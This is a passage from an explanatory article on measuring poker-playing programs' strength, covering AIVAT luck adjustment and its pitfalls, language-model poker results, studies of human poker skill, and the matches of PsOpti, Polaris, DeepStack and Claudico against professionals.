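| HUNL, weak program against a stronger one | 26.308 | 21.546 | 16.051 | 8.301 |

The first row shows the best case. The researchers calculated the value function from the same equilibrium strategy that both players used, so its estimates were almost perfect, and AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 99.8%.

The random opponent played nothing like the equilibrium, and the reduction fell to 75%. Using the random player's strategy as well as the equilibrium player's made the result slightly worse, with a standard deviation of 1.782, probably because this added corrections based on estimates that were wrong for such an opponent.

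In HUNL, the value function came from a very simplified version of the game that didn't distinguish most combinations of cards. AIVAT still cut the standard deviation by 69%, from 13 big blinds to 4 (a big blind was two chips), so a match needs about a tenth as many hands. The starting figure of 13 is lower than DeepStack's 24 partly because the stacks were half as deep.

A program playing against itself has a true win rate of zero. After a million hands, one copy was still ahead by 19 mbb/g by chip count, but by only 0.9 mbb/g using AIVAT.

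DeepStack had much better value estimates. It uses neural networks to estimate the value of every possible hand as it plays, and the researchers used the same estimates for AIVAT. In the version of the AIVAT paper published a year later, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) report that this reduced the standard deviation of a match against humans by 85%, so the same conclusion needed 44 times fewer hands. The intervals of ±220 and ±40 in DeepStack's overall result imply a slightly smaller reduction of 82%, or 30 times fewer hands. The 2018 paper also describes a series of poker tournaments between a program and humans in which 28 matches were enough for a statistically significant result.

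Luck can reverse the result of a short match. Provost and colleagues tested language models over 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, and two of them finished ahead in chips: GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, by 29.05 bb/100, and Claude Opus 4.6 by 20.94 bb/100. After the AIVAT adjustment for luck, these wins became losses of 17.84 and 20.35 bb/100, respectively.

Averaging over the hands that GTO Wizard AI could have held reduced GPT-5.4's win rate from 29.05 to 5.52 bb/100. Luck in the model's cards and the cards on the table accounted for another 9.59, and choices by GTO Wizard AI that happened to favor the model accounted for 13.77. Subtracting both leaves −17.84 bb/100. With a standard deviation of 24 big blinds per hand, the standard error of a 5,000-hand chip count is about 34 bb/100, so a total adjustment of about 47 bb/100 is not especially surprising.

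### Reading a margin of error

Moravčík and colleagues use the ± sign for a 95% interval, but Li and colleagues use it for one standard error. Their result for GPT-5.5 with written poker rules, −57 ± 21 mbb per hand, therefore has a 95% interval of about ±41 mbb.

Comparing two players through a common opponent adds error because both results are uncertain. Li and colleagues measured Claude Opus 4.6 at −80 ± 29 mbb per hand under the same rules, 23 worse than GPT-5.5. The standard error of the difference is √(21² + 29²), or about 36, which is too large to tell which model is better. If the true gap were 23, each model would need about nine times as many hands to narrow the 95% interval to ±23, even with AIVAT.

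### Where AIVAT doesn't help

AIVAT needs the strategy of at least one player, and people can't list the probability of every action they might take with every hand. In a match between two humans, only the card probabilities are available, so AIVAT reduces to MIVAT. With MIVAT's 23% reduction in HUNL, two people whose results varied as much as DeepStack's would still need over 500,000 hands for an interval of ±50 mbb/g. AIVAT can measure how well each person does against the same program, but the one who loses less to the program may not beat the other.

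Outsiders have the same problem if a program's strategy isn't public. Pluribus finished its match against groups of five professionals at −70 mbb/g in chips, with a standard error of 88. Its developers, Brown and Sandholm, used AIVAT with Pluribus's exact action probabilities and estimated a win rate of +48, with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm, who had only the published hands, used the established form of MIVAT with a value function fitted to the data. They got −98 with a standard error of 85, which is hardly more precise than counting chips.

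The records must also include every player's cards, even when the hand ended in a fold, because averaging over possible hands requires them. Kim and Sandholm note that the method can be biased when some of this information is missing. Research servers record every card, but the hand histories that players download from poker sites normally leave out the cards opponents folded.

### Choosing the value function after the match

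The corrections average zero only if the researchers choose the value function without looking at the results. Suppose that in 100 hands of the one-bet game, the bettor gets the unbeatable hand 60 times. A researcher who knows this could value the unbeatable hand at −20 chips and the worthless hand at zero. The average estimate is then −10, so the correction is +10 for each of the 60 unbeatable hands and −10 for each of the other 40. The corrections add 200 chips to the bettor's result, or two per hand, even though the function values the unbeatable hand below the worthless one.

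Corrections this large would also make the results vary widely, which a reader might notice. Kim and Sandholm show that an evaluator with enough freedom can avoid this. They took the 10,000 published Pluribus hands, gave each situation its own adjustable value, and tuned the values to make the results vary as little as possible. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/g, with standard errors between 25 and 113, even though poker players win their chips from one another and can't all come out ahead.

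Kim and Sandholm then tuned the values to produce statistically significant results. For every player, they found one value function that made the player appear to be winning and another that made the player appear to be losing. The chance of getting such results by luck was supposedly below 1 in 10⁶³ in every case.

Kim and Sandholm recommend fixing the value function before seeing the match data. DeepStack's developers trained its networks before it played the professionals, and Kim and Sandholm know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule. They say Brown and Sandholm's results for Pluribus were correct. But a reader who can't check when the researchers chose the value function has to take an AIVAT result partly on trust.

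Their paper also proposes an improvement, a weighted average that gives less influence to hands with uncertain value estimates. To test this on the Pluribus data, they divided the hands into ten groups and evaluated each group with a value function learned from the other nine, so that no hand affected its own correction.

With their main model, weighting reduced the standard error from 99 to 75 mbb/g, which they say is equivalent to needing 43% fewer hands. But 99 is a poor baseline, because simply counting chips gave 88. Compared with the chip count, weighting needs about 27% fewer hands.

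Weighting can also bias the result, because the hands that get less weight may be ones that a player tended to win or lose. Kim and Sandholm estimated this bias at only 3 mbb/g for their main model, but at 80 for two simpler models. Weighting with the simpler models reduced the standard error from 83 to 74 but changed Pluribus's estimated win rate from −80 to about zero, so the ordinary average is a better estimate than theirs.

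## How did early programs do against amateurs and experts?

Human poker players can differ greatly in skill. Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, measured this difference at the 2010 World Series of Poker, which had 57 tournaments in Las Vegas and 32,496 entrants. Using only information from before the series, they classed 720 entrants as highly skilled because they had appeared in published rankings, won a World Series event in an earlier year, or finished among the 250 biggest money winners of 2009.

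The skilled group earned an average return of 30.5% on their entry fees, while everyone else lost 15.6%. The organisers keep about 7.5% of the fees, so the average entrant loses that much. More than a third of the money went into one tournament, the Main Event. Excluding that tournament, the skilled group gained 9.8% and the others lost 13.8%.

A skilled player still had only a small advantage in any one tournament. Levitt and Miles compared skilled players with others in the same event, using pairs in which at least one player had won prize money. The skilled player finished higher 54.9% of the time. A past World Series title was weak evidence that someone would be a hard opponent, since the 311 past champions lost 14.3% on their entry fees, hardly better than players with no credentials.

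In *Beyond Chance?* (2015), Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder asked how long people have to play before skill outweighs chance. They bought records of 76.9 million hands of no-limit hold'em from an online poker site, mostly from tables of about six players. They ranked everyone who played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, then compared the best and worst players' winnings in randomly drawn hands from the next six months.

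They counted skill as outweighing chance once the better group was ahead more than 75% of the time. If skill decides a fraction s of contests and the rest are coin tosses, the better player wins s + (1 − s)/2 of them, which is 75% when s is one half. The best 1% of players reached that level against the worst 1% after 1,471 hands, and the best 10% reached it against the worst 10% after 6,512.

The best 1% of players won 21.2 bb/100 more than the worst 1%, and the best tenth won about 10 bb/100 more than the worst tenth, which are enormous differences in skill. The best tenth won only 0.9 bb/100 more than the next-best tenth. Halving the gap quadruples the number of hands needed, so separating those two groups with the same confidence would take something like 800,000 hands. A match between a good program and a top professional is more like this comparison between the top two groups.

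### Near-equilibrium programs meet the public

The University of Alberta's poker researchers began with heads-up limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet. The matches described here were early tests of one program against people of very different abilities. They don't show what programs can do now, because researchers essentially solved this game in 2015.

Bets in limit hold'em are one "small bet" in the first two rounds and twice that in the last two. The small bet equals the big blind, so a win rate of 0.05 small bets per hand is 50 mbb/g. Results vary less than in no-limit hold'em, with a standard deviation of about six big blinds per hand compared with 24 in the DeepStack match.

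*Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* (Billings, Burch and colleagues, 2003) describes the programs PsOpti1 and PsOpti2. The researchers shrank the game by a factor of 100 billion, mainly by sorting each player's possible hands into six or seven groups and treating all the hands in a group alike. They solved the smaller game and used its equilibrium strategy in the real one. The programs played this fixed strategy whoever the opponent was. Alberta's earlier program, Poki, had a winning record online against weak players, but strong players could beat it easily.

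More than 100 volunteers played the new programs through a public web page. The paper lists 15 of PsOpti1's opponents individually: 14 players graded from novice to master, and a world-class professional known as "thecount". Combining their results by grade gives these human win rates, with 95% intervals based on a standard deviation of six big blinds:

| Grade | Players | Hands | Win rate against PsOpti1 (mbb/g) |
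|---|---|---|---|
| Master or world-class | 4 | 10,896 | +100 ± 113 |
| Experienced | 4 | 7,502 | +8 ± 136 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 16,766 | −44 ± 91 |
| Novice | 5 | 7,555 | −160 ± 135 |

Stronger players got better results. The gap of 260 mbb/g between the top and bottom grades is statistically significant, but the gaps between neighbouring grades are not. One person played 16,288 of the intermediate hands.

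Two of these opponents co-wrote the paper. Billings, whom the paper lists as a master, won 228 mbb/g, the best result of anyone who played more than 1,000 hands. Knowing how the program worked may have helped him as much as his poker skill did. Without the two authors, the top grade won 54 mbb/g and the experienced players lost 45, about as much as the intermediate players did.

PsOpti2 played fewer hands, and its results matched its opponents' skill less closely. An intermediate player beat it by 117 mbb/g over 2,448 hands, while an experienced player lost to it by 167 mbb/g over 1,001 hands. Luck alone could explain either result.

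Billings and colleagues suspected that the pattern arose because weaker players often make mistakes that lose money even against an equilibrium strategy, while very good players rarely do.

Most of the volunteers had trouble adjusting to the program. One experienced player lost a 1,000-hand match and concluded that "the bot has me figured out now", although it was playing exactly as it had at the start. Others became frustrated and played worse after one of the program's strange-looking plays happened to win.

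Billings's own results against PsOpti2 are the paper's closest thing to a measurement of learning. He won 17 mbb/g in his first 1,147 hands and 170 mbb/g in a later 2,880. The improvement of 153 mbb/g has a 95% interval of about ±410, so it could easily be luck.

### Seven thousand hands against "thecount"

Gautam Rao, who played online as "thecount", was the biggest winner in the history of the oldest online poker game. He specialized in tables of five or fewer players, and Billings and colleagues also considered him exceptional at two-player hold'em. He played PsOpti1 for 7,030 hands over several days and finished about 337 small bets ahead, a win rate of 48 mbb/g (46 in the paper's graph of the match). The 95% interval is about ±140 mbb/g, so the match did not show which was better.

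The lead changed several times. After a lucky start for the program, Rao won about 200 mbb/g over the next 2,000 hands. He then lost 300 small bets in fewer than 400 hands, at least as fast as if he had folded every hand. He believed frustration had made him play below his best. He slipped further the next day and stopped to rethink after 3,700 hands, when he was 200 small bets behind.

Rao's usual style was very aggressive, because most people eventually fold when an opponent keeps betting. But PsOpti1 would call to the end with nothing better than a jack or queen high, so Rao began to bet less aggressively. He won 600 small bets in the next 1,100 hands, though he credited some of that to good cards. Because he knew that the program did not model its opponents, he could test it for weaknesses in a methodical, predictable way that a human opponent would have punished.

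Rao, an expert, lost 54 mbb/g before the break and won about 161 after it. This suggests that he learned to beat the program, but the difference of 215 mbb/g has a 95% interval of roughly ±280, so it could be due to chance. He also took the break because he was losing, so his results before it probably make his play look worse than it was.

A later analysis removed much of the luck using DIVAT, which judges the players' decisions in hindsight. It put Rao's overall advantage at 11 mbb/g, or 77 small bets, with an interval of about ±49 mbb/g. By this measure, his collapse was entirely bad luck. The players were close to even for the first 3,000 hands, Rao gained an edge around when he changed his style, and then play was roughly even again. He may well have learned something, but it was worth far less than 600 small bets.

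The same analysis found that Rao folded about 16% of his hands before the flop, which was too many and cost him 80 mbb/g. He won nearly all of it back on the flop. The folding may have been a habit from the larger tables where he usually played.

Billings and colleagues thought that a master could eventually win 200 mbb/g or more from these programs, but only with a good understanding of their design, which is hard to learn from ordinary play. Rao said that "once you add opponent modeling to it, it will kill everyone."

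### Polaris in 2007

Alberta's next major test was at an artificial intelligence conference in Vancouver in July 2007. Polaris, a collection of programs with different styles, played limit hold'em against two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. Laak mainly played tournaments, and Eslami played high-stakes cash games. According to *In Poker Match Against a Machine, Humans Are Better Bluffers* (Markoff, 2007), they were not the best players in the world, but the researchers argued that the two players' knowledge of computing made them more effective opponents than higher-ranked professionals.

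In each of four sessions, Laak and Eslami played about 500 duplicate hands each. The small bet was $10, and a side had to finish at least 25 small bets ahead to win a session. The results come from the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, and the styles from Boyle (2007), in *Humans Beat Poker Bot ... Barely*:

| Session | Style of Polaris | Eslami | Laak | Humans combined | Result |
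|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Mr. Pink", near equilibrium | +$395 | −$465 | −$70 | Draw |
| 2 | "Agent Orange", aggressive and adaptive | −$2,495 | +$1,570 | −$925 | Polaris won |
| 3 | A mixture of three programs | −$635 | +$1,455 | +$820 | Humans won |
| 4 | "Mr. Pink" again | +$460 | +$110 | +$570 | Humans won |

The humans won two sessions and lost one, but their total profit was only $395 over 3,990 hands, or about 10 mbb/g. According to the University of Alberta, one or two hands could account for that profit if Polaris folded where the person with the same cards continued. The university found no statistically significant difference between the sides, and its analysis after the match suggested that Polaris may have made slightly better decisions.

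The 25-bet rule was too lenient to filter out luck. With the usual maximum of four bets per round, a player can lose 24 small bets in a single hand. Over the ten official sessions of 2007 and 2008, the combined result had a standard deviation of about 70 small bets. One of two equally good sides would therefore have been declared the winner in about 70% of sessions.

Laak and Eslami did better on the second day, after taking the records of the first day's hands and discussing them for hours. Billings called this a major advantage that they wouldn't have had against human opponents (quoted by Wise in *Representing mankind*). After the second session, Eslami had said that Polaris was "beating me like a drum". He then slowed down and thought carefully about every decision.

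Polson (2007), in *Laak, Eslami conquer pokerbot*, reports that he also said he had stopped bluffing with hands such as a three and a four. He thought he had found a slight weakness in how Polaris handled hands with a king and a low card, and exploited it more than he normally would. Laak said that Agent Orange had puzzled them. Its programmers had made it more aggressive by having it treat each pot as 7% bigger than it was.

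The humans went from 99.5 small bets behind on the first day to 139 ahead on the second. This swing of about 1.7 standard errors is suggestive but not conclusive, and the programmers had changed Polaris's style between the two days. Sessions 1 and 4 allow a fairer comparison if Mr. Pink played both. The humans improved by 64 small bets from session 1 to session 4, which luck could easily explain. Even that comparison is uncertain, because Wise describes a mixture of programs in the final session, with a flaw that made it easier for Laak to read.

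After the match, Laak suggested that the researchers could beat him by toning down Agent Orange by half and switching at random between it and Mr. Pink from hand to hand.

### Polaris in 2008

For the rematch, the researchers changed Polaris so that it tried to identify each opponent's style and switched to a strategy to counter it. Michael Bowling, who led the research group, said this made it harder for the players to compare notes, because Polaris could play differently against each of them. "Switching strategies really threw the humans for a loop," he said in Johnson's *AI Beats Human Poker Champions* (2008). The University of Alberta's *Artificial Intelligence takes home the pot at the poker table* (2008) explains that somebody who had watched Polaris in one match might then face a completely different strategy.

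The opponents were also better suited to the game. Matt Hawrilenko was one of the world's strongest heads-up limit players, and IJay Palansky specialised in limit hold'em. Kyle Hendon mainly played no-limit at small tables but had a background in limit. Bryce Paradis, another heads-up limit specialist, had helped develop Polaris, so he played only an exhibition match, which ended in a draw.

Each of the six official matches again used about 500 hands per player, with duplicate cards. Two took place remotely before the four live matches in Las Vegas. These are the human results in small bets of $1,000, from the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition*:

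| Match | Players and results | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote 1 | Hawrilenko +199.5, Palansky −174 | +25.5 | Humans won |
| Remote 2 | Grudzien −2, Hendon −118 | −120 | Polaris won |
| Live 1 | Grudzien −42, Hendon +37 | −5 | Draw |
| Live 2 | McRoberts +89.5, Acosta −39.5 | +50 | Humans won |
| Live 3 | Newhouse +251.5, Palansky −307.5 | −56 | Polaris won |
| Live 4 | Hawrilenko −60.5, Palansky −29 | −89.5 | Polaris won |

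Polaris won three matches, lost two and drew one. It finished 195 small bets ahead over about 6,000 hands, or 32 mbb/g. With a standard deviation of 70 small bets per match, the 95% interval is roughly ±56 mbb/g. Polaris may have been the better player, but at that win rate it would have needed about three times as many hands for a statistically significant win.

Two pairs played Polaris twice, which might have shown whether experience helped. Nick Grudzien and Hendon did 115 small bets better in their second match, while Hawrilenko and Palansky, who had more expertise in limit hold'em, did 115 worse.

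Neither pair had much chance to learn. Hawrilenko played only about 1,000 hands against Polaris. Rao played seven times as many against PsOpti1, which never changed its strategy. A specialist with as little practice against a program as Hawrilenko had must rely mainly on what he already knows about playing people.

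## How strong were the professionals who lost to DeepStack?

A player who finished the match against DeepStack had 3,000 hands to learn how it played, three times as many as Matt Hawrilenko had against Polaris. DeepStack won easily. How much that proves depends on who its opponents were and how hard they tried, but the researchers collected little information about either.

### Three thousand hands in four weeks

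Moravčík and colleagues recruited professionals through referrals from the International Federation of Poker. Thirty-three people from 17 countries took part between 7 November and 12 December 2016. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands through an online interface. They could play up to four games at once, as is common on poker sites, but few played more than two.

The games used play money, but the researchers offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the top three players who finished in time. They ranked the players by AIVAT, the luck-adjusted score, so a run of good cards was unlikely to win anyone a prize.

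At the study's average pace, 3,000 hands took about 37 hours at one table, so the winner earned about 135 dollars an hour. The player in fourth place won no prize. The prizes averaged 265 dollars across all 33 players, or about seven dollars an hour for a full match.

DeepStack approximates a Nash equilibrium without storing a strategy for the whole game. Each time it has to act, it calculates a new strategy for the current situation, usually looking ahead to the end of the betting round. It considers only folding, calling, two or three sizes of bet, and going all-in. Beyond that point, it uses neural networks, trained on millions of random poker situations, to estimate how much each possible hand is worth to each player. DeepStack then chooses an action at random, using the probabilities it has calculated, and discards the strategy. For its next decision, it keeps only the probability that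 it holds each possible hand, given its own actions so far, and a limit on what the opponent could expect to win with each of theirs. It doesn't use the opponent's habits, so it plays the same way against everyone.

### What the finishers lost

Only 11 of the 33 players finished. These are DeepStack's win rates against them, in mbb/g with 95% intervals:

| Player | Adjusted for luck | Counting chips |
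|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | 70 ± 119 | −515 ± 575 |
| Stanislav Voloshin | 126 ± 103 | −65 ± 648 |
| Prakshat Shrimankar | 139 ± 97 | 174 ± 667 |
| Ivan Shabalin | 170 ± 99 | 153 ± 633 |
| Lucas Schaumann | 207 ± 87 | 160 ± 576 |
| Phil Laak | 212 ± 143 | 774 ± 677 |
| Kaishi Sun | 363 ± 116 | 5 ± 729 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | 411 ± 138 | −87 ± 753 |
| Antonio Parlavecchio | 618 ± 212 | 1,096 ± 962 |
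| Pol Dmit (finished late) | 1,008 ± 156 | 883 ± 793 |
| Muskan Sethi | 1,009 ± 184 | 2,144 ± 1,019 |

The figures are the same in the January 2017 preprint and the version that *Science* published that March.

After the adjustment, DeepStack was ahead of all 11 players, by an average of 394 mbb/g. Every result except Sturc's is statistically significant. His interval runs from a loss of 189 mbb/g to a win of 49 mbb/g.

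Sturc, Voloshin and Lesnoy all finished ahead in chips. Sturc won 1,545 big blinds, almost eight full stacks, but his score was negative after AIVAT adjusted it for luck. Lesnoy would have won the second prize if the researchers had ranked players by chips, but he came eighth by the adjusted score.

Sethi and Dmit each lost about 1,000 mbb/g, more than the 750 they would have lost by folding every hand. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because even the smallest losses in their confidence intervals are 825 and 852 mbb/g.

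The five best finishers lost an average of 142 mbb/g after AIVAT's adjustment for luck, although in chips they finished 19 mbb/g ahead of DeepStack. Their adjusted loss is close to the 147 mbb/g that Libratus won from four specialists, but this does not show that they were as strong as specialists. They were grouped by their results, and any 11 players have a best five, whatever their standard. Some of the five probably also benefited from luck that AIVAT could not remove, so their true average loss was probably a little higher. A fairer test would have identified the strongest players before the match, as Levitt and Miles did with tournament entrants.

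### Skill and effort

If all 11 finishers had been equally good, the luck left after the adjustment would have given their results a standard deviation of about 70 mbb/g. The actual figure is about 340, so most of the differences between them were not due to luck. Sethi lost 939 mbb/g more than Sturc, almost 19 times the margin that a professional hopes to win from an opponent.

Differences this large also make the average less informative. The average loss of 394 mbb/g has an interval of only ±41 for these 11 players, but about ±230 if they are treated as a random sample of similar professionals, because a few very weak players can change the average a lot. The median finisher, Laak, lost 212 mbb/g.

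Differences in skill are the obvious explanation, since the players were self-described professionals. Laak, for example, was mainly a tournament player when he faced Polaris in 2007.

Some players may also not have tried very hard. Johnston (2017), in *AI's defeat of pro poker players a 'paradigm shift', say scientists*, interviewed Dara O'Kearney, an Irish professional who stopped after 456 hands. O'Kearney said that using play money may have skewed the results slightly, and that he probably doesn't play his best when mistakes cost him nothing. Losing players have an obvious reason to say this, but the prize structure supports his account, because once players were far behind the leaders, their decisions were unlikely to affect what they earned.

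This explanation doesn't easily account for the two players who lost most, Sethi and Dmit. Both played all 3,000 hands, and Dmit continued after the deadline. That took some commitment, although they may not have been concentrating much.

The records of the hands give some evidence of how people played. In *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) built their own version of DeepStack and checked whether it made the same choices as the original. They found that many of the original's human opponents "acted far from" what programs and professionals consider sound strategy. This made the two programs hard to compare once the human had acted, so they compared only the first action of a hand.

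Noam Brown, who co-wrote the paper, had also developed Libratus, DeepStack's main rival, but the records are public, so others can check the observation. It suggests that much of DeepStack's profit came from its opponents' plain strategic errors, but it doesn't explain why they made them. A player may call too often because they don't know how many weak hands to play in HUNL, or because they are bored and want to see the next card.

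The researchers could have separated skill from effort by randomly assigning players to different stakes or by collecting their past results in HUNL. But all the players had the same incentives, and the paper reports no measure of their skill from before the match.

### The 22 players who stopped early

Two-thirds of the players didn't finish. Combining the individual results, with each hand counting equally, gives these adjusted losses:

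| Group | Players | Hands | Loss to DeepStack (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 3,000 hands | 11 | 33,000 | 394 ± 41 |
| Stopped after 1,000 to 2,000 | 5 | 7,817 | 853 ± 130 |
| Stopped before 1,000 | 17 | 4,035 | 528 ± 151 |
| All players | 33 | 44,852 | 486 ± 40 |

As a group, the 22 who stopped early lost 742 mbb/g, almost exactly what they would have lost by folding every hand. They lost 348 ± 108 mbb/g more than the finishers, a difference too large to be explained by luck.

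Players who were losing heavily may have given up, especially once a prize looked out of reach. Less committed players may have played carelessly and lost interest sooner. The finishers also had more time to learn, and their averages include any improvement that resulted. Each of these would produce the same pattern.

Some players must have left for reasons other than losing, since seven of the 22 were ahead in chips when they stopped, including two of the five who had played more than 1,000 hands. A professional can usually find a better use for 37 hours than playing for a small chance of a prize, and the best players are likely to have the most profitable alternatives. The study may therefore have lost some of its strongest players as well as its weakest.

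O'Kearney might have been one of the stronger players. He lost 78 ± 250 mbb/g and thought the program was "a bit better than me, but not massively better". Eyal Eshkar lost 18 ± 608 in 191 hands, and Stas Tishekvich won 45 ± 433 in 295. Only two other players had adjusted results better than break-even, after 102 and 32 hands. With intervals this wide, any of the five could have been an excellent player or a poor one.

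Press reports often mentioned only the players who finished. Scientific American's *Time to Fold, Humans* describes DeepStack playing 11 people, all of whom completed their matches, and Science News' *Winning against a computer isn’t in the cards for poker pros* also reports 11 opponents. Leaving out the other 22 makes DeepStack's win look smaller, because its margin over all 33 players was higher, at 486 mbb/g. The omission matters more for judging the opponents' strength, since the 11 were the people who chose to keep playing.

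### Was DeepStack's style unfamiliar?

Sturc, who finished highest, was president of the Austrian Pokersport Association and had studied poker and artificial intelligence in graduate school. He told CNN (2017) that he tried to think like a computer and did not play exactly as he would against a person. DeepStack bet more than he expected, which made it hard to tell its bluffs from its good hands. He called its style "unconventional ... but very solid".

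Sturc also said that he had to adapt when he realised that the program was adapting to him, but Michael Bowling, who led the DeepStack project, told CNN that the program doesn't learn from an opponent's strategy during play. One of the volunteers who played PsOpti1 had made the same mistake years earlier. This mistake is easy to make because a program that chooses its actions at random will sometimes make several large bets in a row, which can look like a change of plan.

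O'Kearney had the opposite impression. He told Johnston that DeepStack played like some humans who base their game on game theory, and that he could not have told from its play that it was a computer. Whether its style was unfamiliar therefore depended on the player. Sturc's background may have helped him, but he is only one player, and his result was not clearly better than those of the next few finishers.

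Because DeepStack's strategy never changed, players who learned to deal with it should have lost less in their later hands. For a typical finisher, the difference between the first and second 1,500 hands would have an interval of about ±275 mbb/g, too wide to detect anything short of a dramatic improvement. Across all 11 finishers, the interval would shrink to about ±83 mbb/g, narrow enough to detect substantial learning in the group as a whole.

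Moravčík and colleagues released the hands needed to compare the players' early and late results, but their paper reports only each player's total. In such a comparison, tiredness or fading interest could cancel out the effect of what the players learned. The comparison also couldn't show how they would have done in a much longer match.

### The dispute over specialists

Brown and Sandholm, who developed Libratus, called the DeepStack study an "internet experiment" against professionals "who are not specialists in HUNL". They had an interest in the comparison and gave no details about individual players, but the available evidence mostly supports them. O'Kearney said that HUNL was not his speciality and that a specialist might do better. According to FA Magazine, Sandholm said that his program had faced better professionals than DeepStack had, and Bowling conceded the point. Nautilus reported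 that participants in the Libratus match also thought DeepStack had faced less fierce competition.

Being a specialist can matter even among famous players. Doug Polk, who had been on the team that beat Claudico, won about $1.2 million from Daniel Negreanu in a public HUNL match that ended in 2021. According to Schmid, many considered Polk the best HUNL specialist in the world. Negreanu had won more than $42 million and been named the best poker player of the decade in 2014. Polk also prepared with Supremus, a program that Zarick and colleagues developed from DeepStack's design, so the result reflects more than his experience of the game.

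Moravčík and colleagues' claims about DeepStack varied. In the preprint, they called it the first program to defeat professional players at HUNL and said they were certain that it was outperforming "our pool of professional players". In the *Science* version, they made the plainer claim that DeepStack beat professionals with statistical significance, and in a note they described Libratus's opponents as heads-up specialists. But a summary that their institute published in May 2017 is still titled "First AI to Outplay Human Poker Pros".

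DeepStack's claim to be first is defensible for professionals in general, because its study ended in December 2016, a month before Libratus began its match. The claim would mislead readers if they took it to mean that DeepStack had beaten the best HUNL players, because nobody had tested DeepStack against them.

Murray Campbell, who helped build the chess computer Deep Blue and worked on neither poker program, told Science News that DeepStack had "a huge margin of victory". But he told Scientific American that it wasn't clear which program was superior, because Libratus had played more elite professionals while DeepStack had won by more. DeepStack's margin was more than three times as large, but the two programs had no opponents in common. Weaker opposition alone could explain the difference, as could a stronger program or a combination of the two.

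A match between programs would have given more direct evidence. In *Science AMA Series*, a public question session, the Libratus developers Sandholm and Brown (2017) pointed out that nobody had published a result showing DeepStack beating an earlier program. They said they had offered a match against their own Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and that the DeepStack team had refused. They concluded that there was no indication that DeepStack was "even the second-best AI for the game".

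This account comes from one team and omits the other's reasons. Moravčík and colleagues did not trust head-to-head results to show how exploitable a program is, so they had instead tested DeepStack with a computed opponent that searches for weaknesses, and it found none.

Zarick and colleagues later played their rebuilt DeepStack against Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 competition. The rebuilt program lost by 63 mbb/g over 150,000 hands. The researchers report a standard error of 40, so the 95% interval (about ±78) includes zero. The program also differed from the original, although its neural networks were slightly more accurate at the two most important stages. The result gives some reason to doubt that DeepStack was the strongest program of its time, but little reason to doubt its victory over the 33 professionals, who lost by far more than 63 mbb/g.

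Bowling also questioned whether the Libratus match showed people at their best, since they played continuously for nearly a month. DeepStack's opponents could spread about 37 hours of poker over four weeks, so they had less reason to be tired, but they also had far less time to find DeepStack's weaknesses.

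## What happened when heads-up specialists had weeks to find weaknesses?

Specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em (HUNL) had far more time than DeepStack's opponents in two matches at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh. Four specialists beat Claudico in 2015, playing 20,000 hands each over two weeks. Libratus beat four specialists in 2017, when each played 30,000 hands over 20 days. In the evenings, both teams of specialists searched the day's hands for weaknesses.

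### Claudico's opponents

Tuomas Sandholm, Noam Brown and Sam Ganzfried built Claudico at Carnegie Mellon University. From 24 April to 8 May 2015, it played Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. Polk had published a ranking of heads-up no-limit Texas hold 'em players with himself first, Kim second, Li third and, apparently, Les in the top ten. Ganzfried (2015) writes in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that such lists are largely subjective, but partly reflect long matches between top players and who refuses to play whom.

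Walters and Watts (2015) report in *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point of "Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence"* that the players had two sessions a day of 750 to 800 hands each, with one rest day. The players played from 11 a.m. to 10 p.m. and often studied for several hours afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015).

The organisers used duplicate cards, pairing Polk with Les and Kim with Li in separate rooms. Spice and Watts give the final chip totals, which correspond to these win rates:

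| Player | Chips won from Claudico | Win rate (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Bjorn Li | +529,033 | +265 |
| Doug Polk | +213,671 | +107 |
| Dong Kim | +70,491 | +35 |
| Jason Les | −80,482 | −40 |
| Team | +732,713 | +92 |

The chips were play money, but the players shared $100,000. Each got $10,000, and the top three split the other $60,000 in proportion to how far they finished ahead of the player in last place. By that formula, Li earned about $44,700. A player in third place still earned more for each extra chip, while DeepStack's opponents earned nothing unless they finished in the top three.

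### A win or a tie?

Carnegie Mellon called the result a "statistical tie". Ganzfried reports that the humans' lead was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at the usual 95%. If the test was two-sided, the standard error was between 47 and 56 mbb/g. The 95% confidence interval for their lead therefore runs from zero or slightly below to between 183 and 201 mbb/g.

Calling such a result a "tie" is misleading. The match came close to ruling out that the sides were equal, and its result was also consistent with the humans winning at almost four times the 50 mbb/g that a professional hopes to win. Schmid describes the result as on the very edge of the statistical test. Polk told the Los Angeles Times that he doubted the researchers would have called it a tie if Claudico had been ahead.

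*Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) reports that Sandholm also argued that the humans' lead was less than half of one per cent of the $170 million in play money bet during the match. But the total bet doesn't show how much of a lead is luck. Judging that requires knowing how much the results vary from hand to hand. A side that won exactly nine chips on every hand would clearly be better, even if it had to bet 2,000 chips each time.

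The humans were ahead on nine of the 13 full days of play. That is weak evidence too, because if the two sides were equally strong, the humans would do at least that well about 13% of the time.

For comparison, Ganzfried cites two challenge matches of 15,000 hands between leading players. Kim beat Nick Frame by 139 mbb/g, and Polk beat Ben Sulsky by 247 mbb/g. Claudico lost by less than Frame or Sulsky did, but luck could account for much of the difference. If results varied as much as they did against DeepStack, the 95% interval for each 15,000-hand match would be about ±380 mbb/g.

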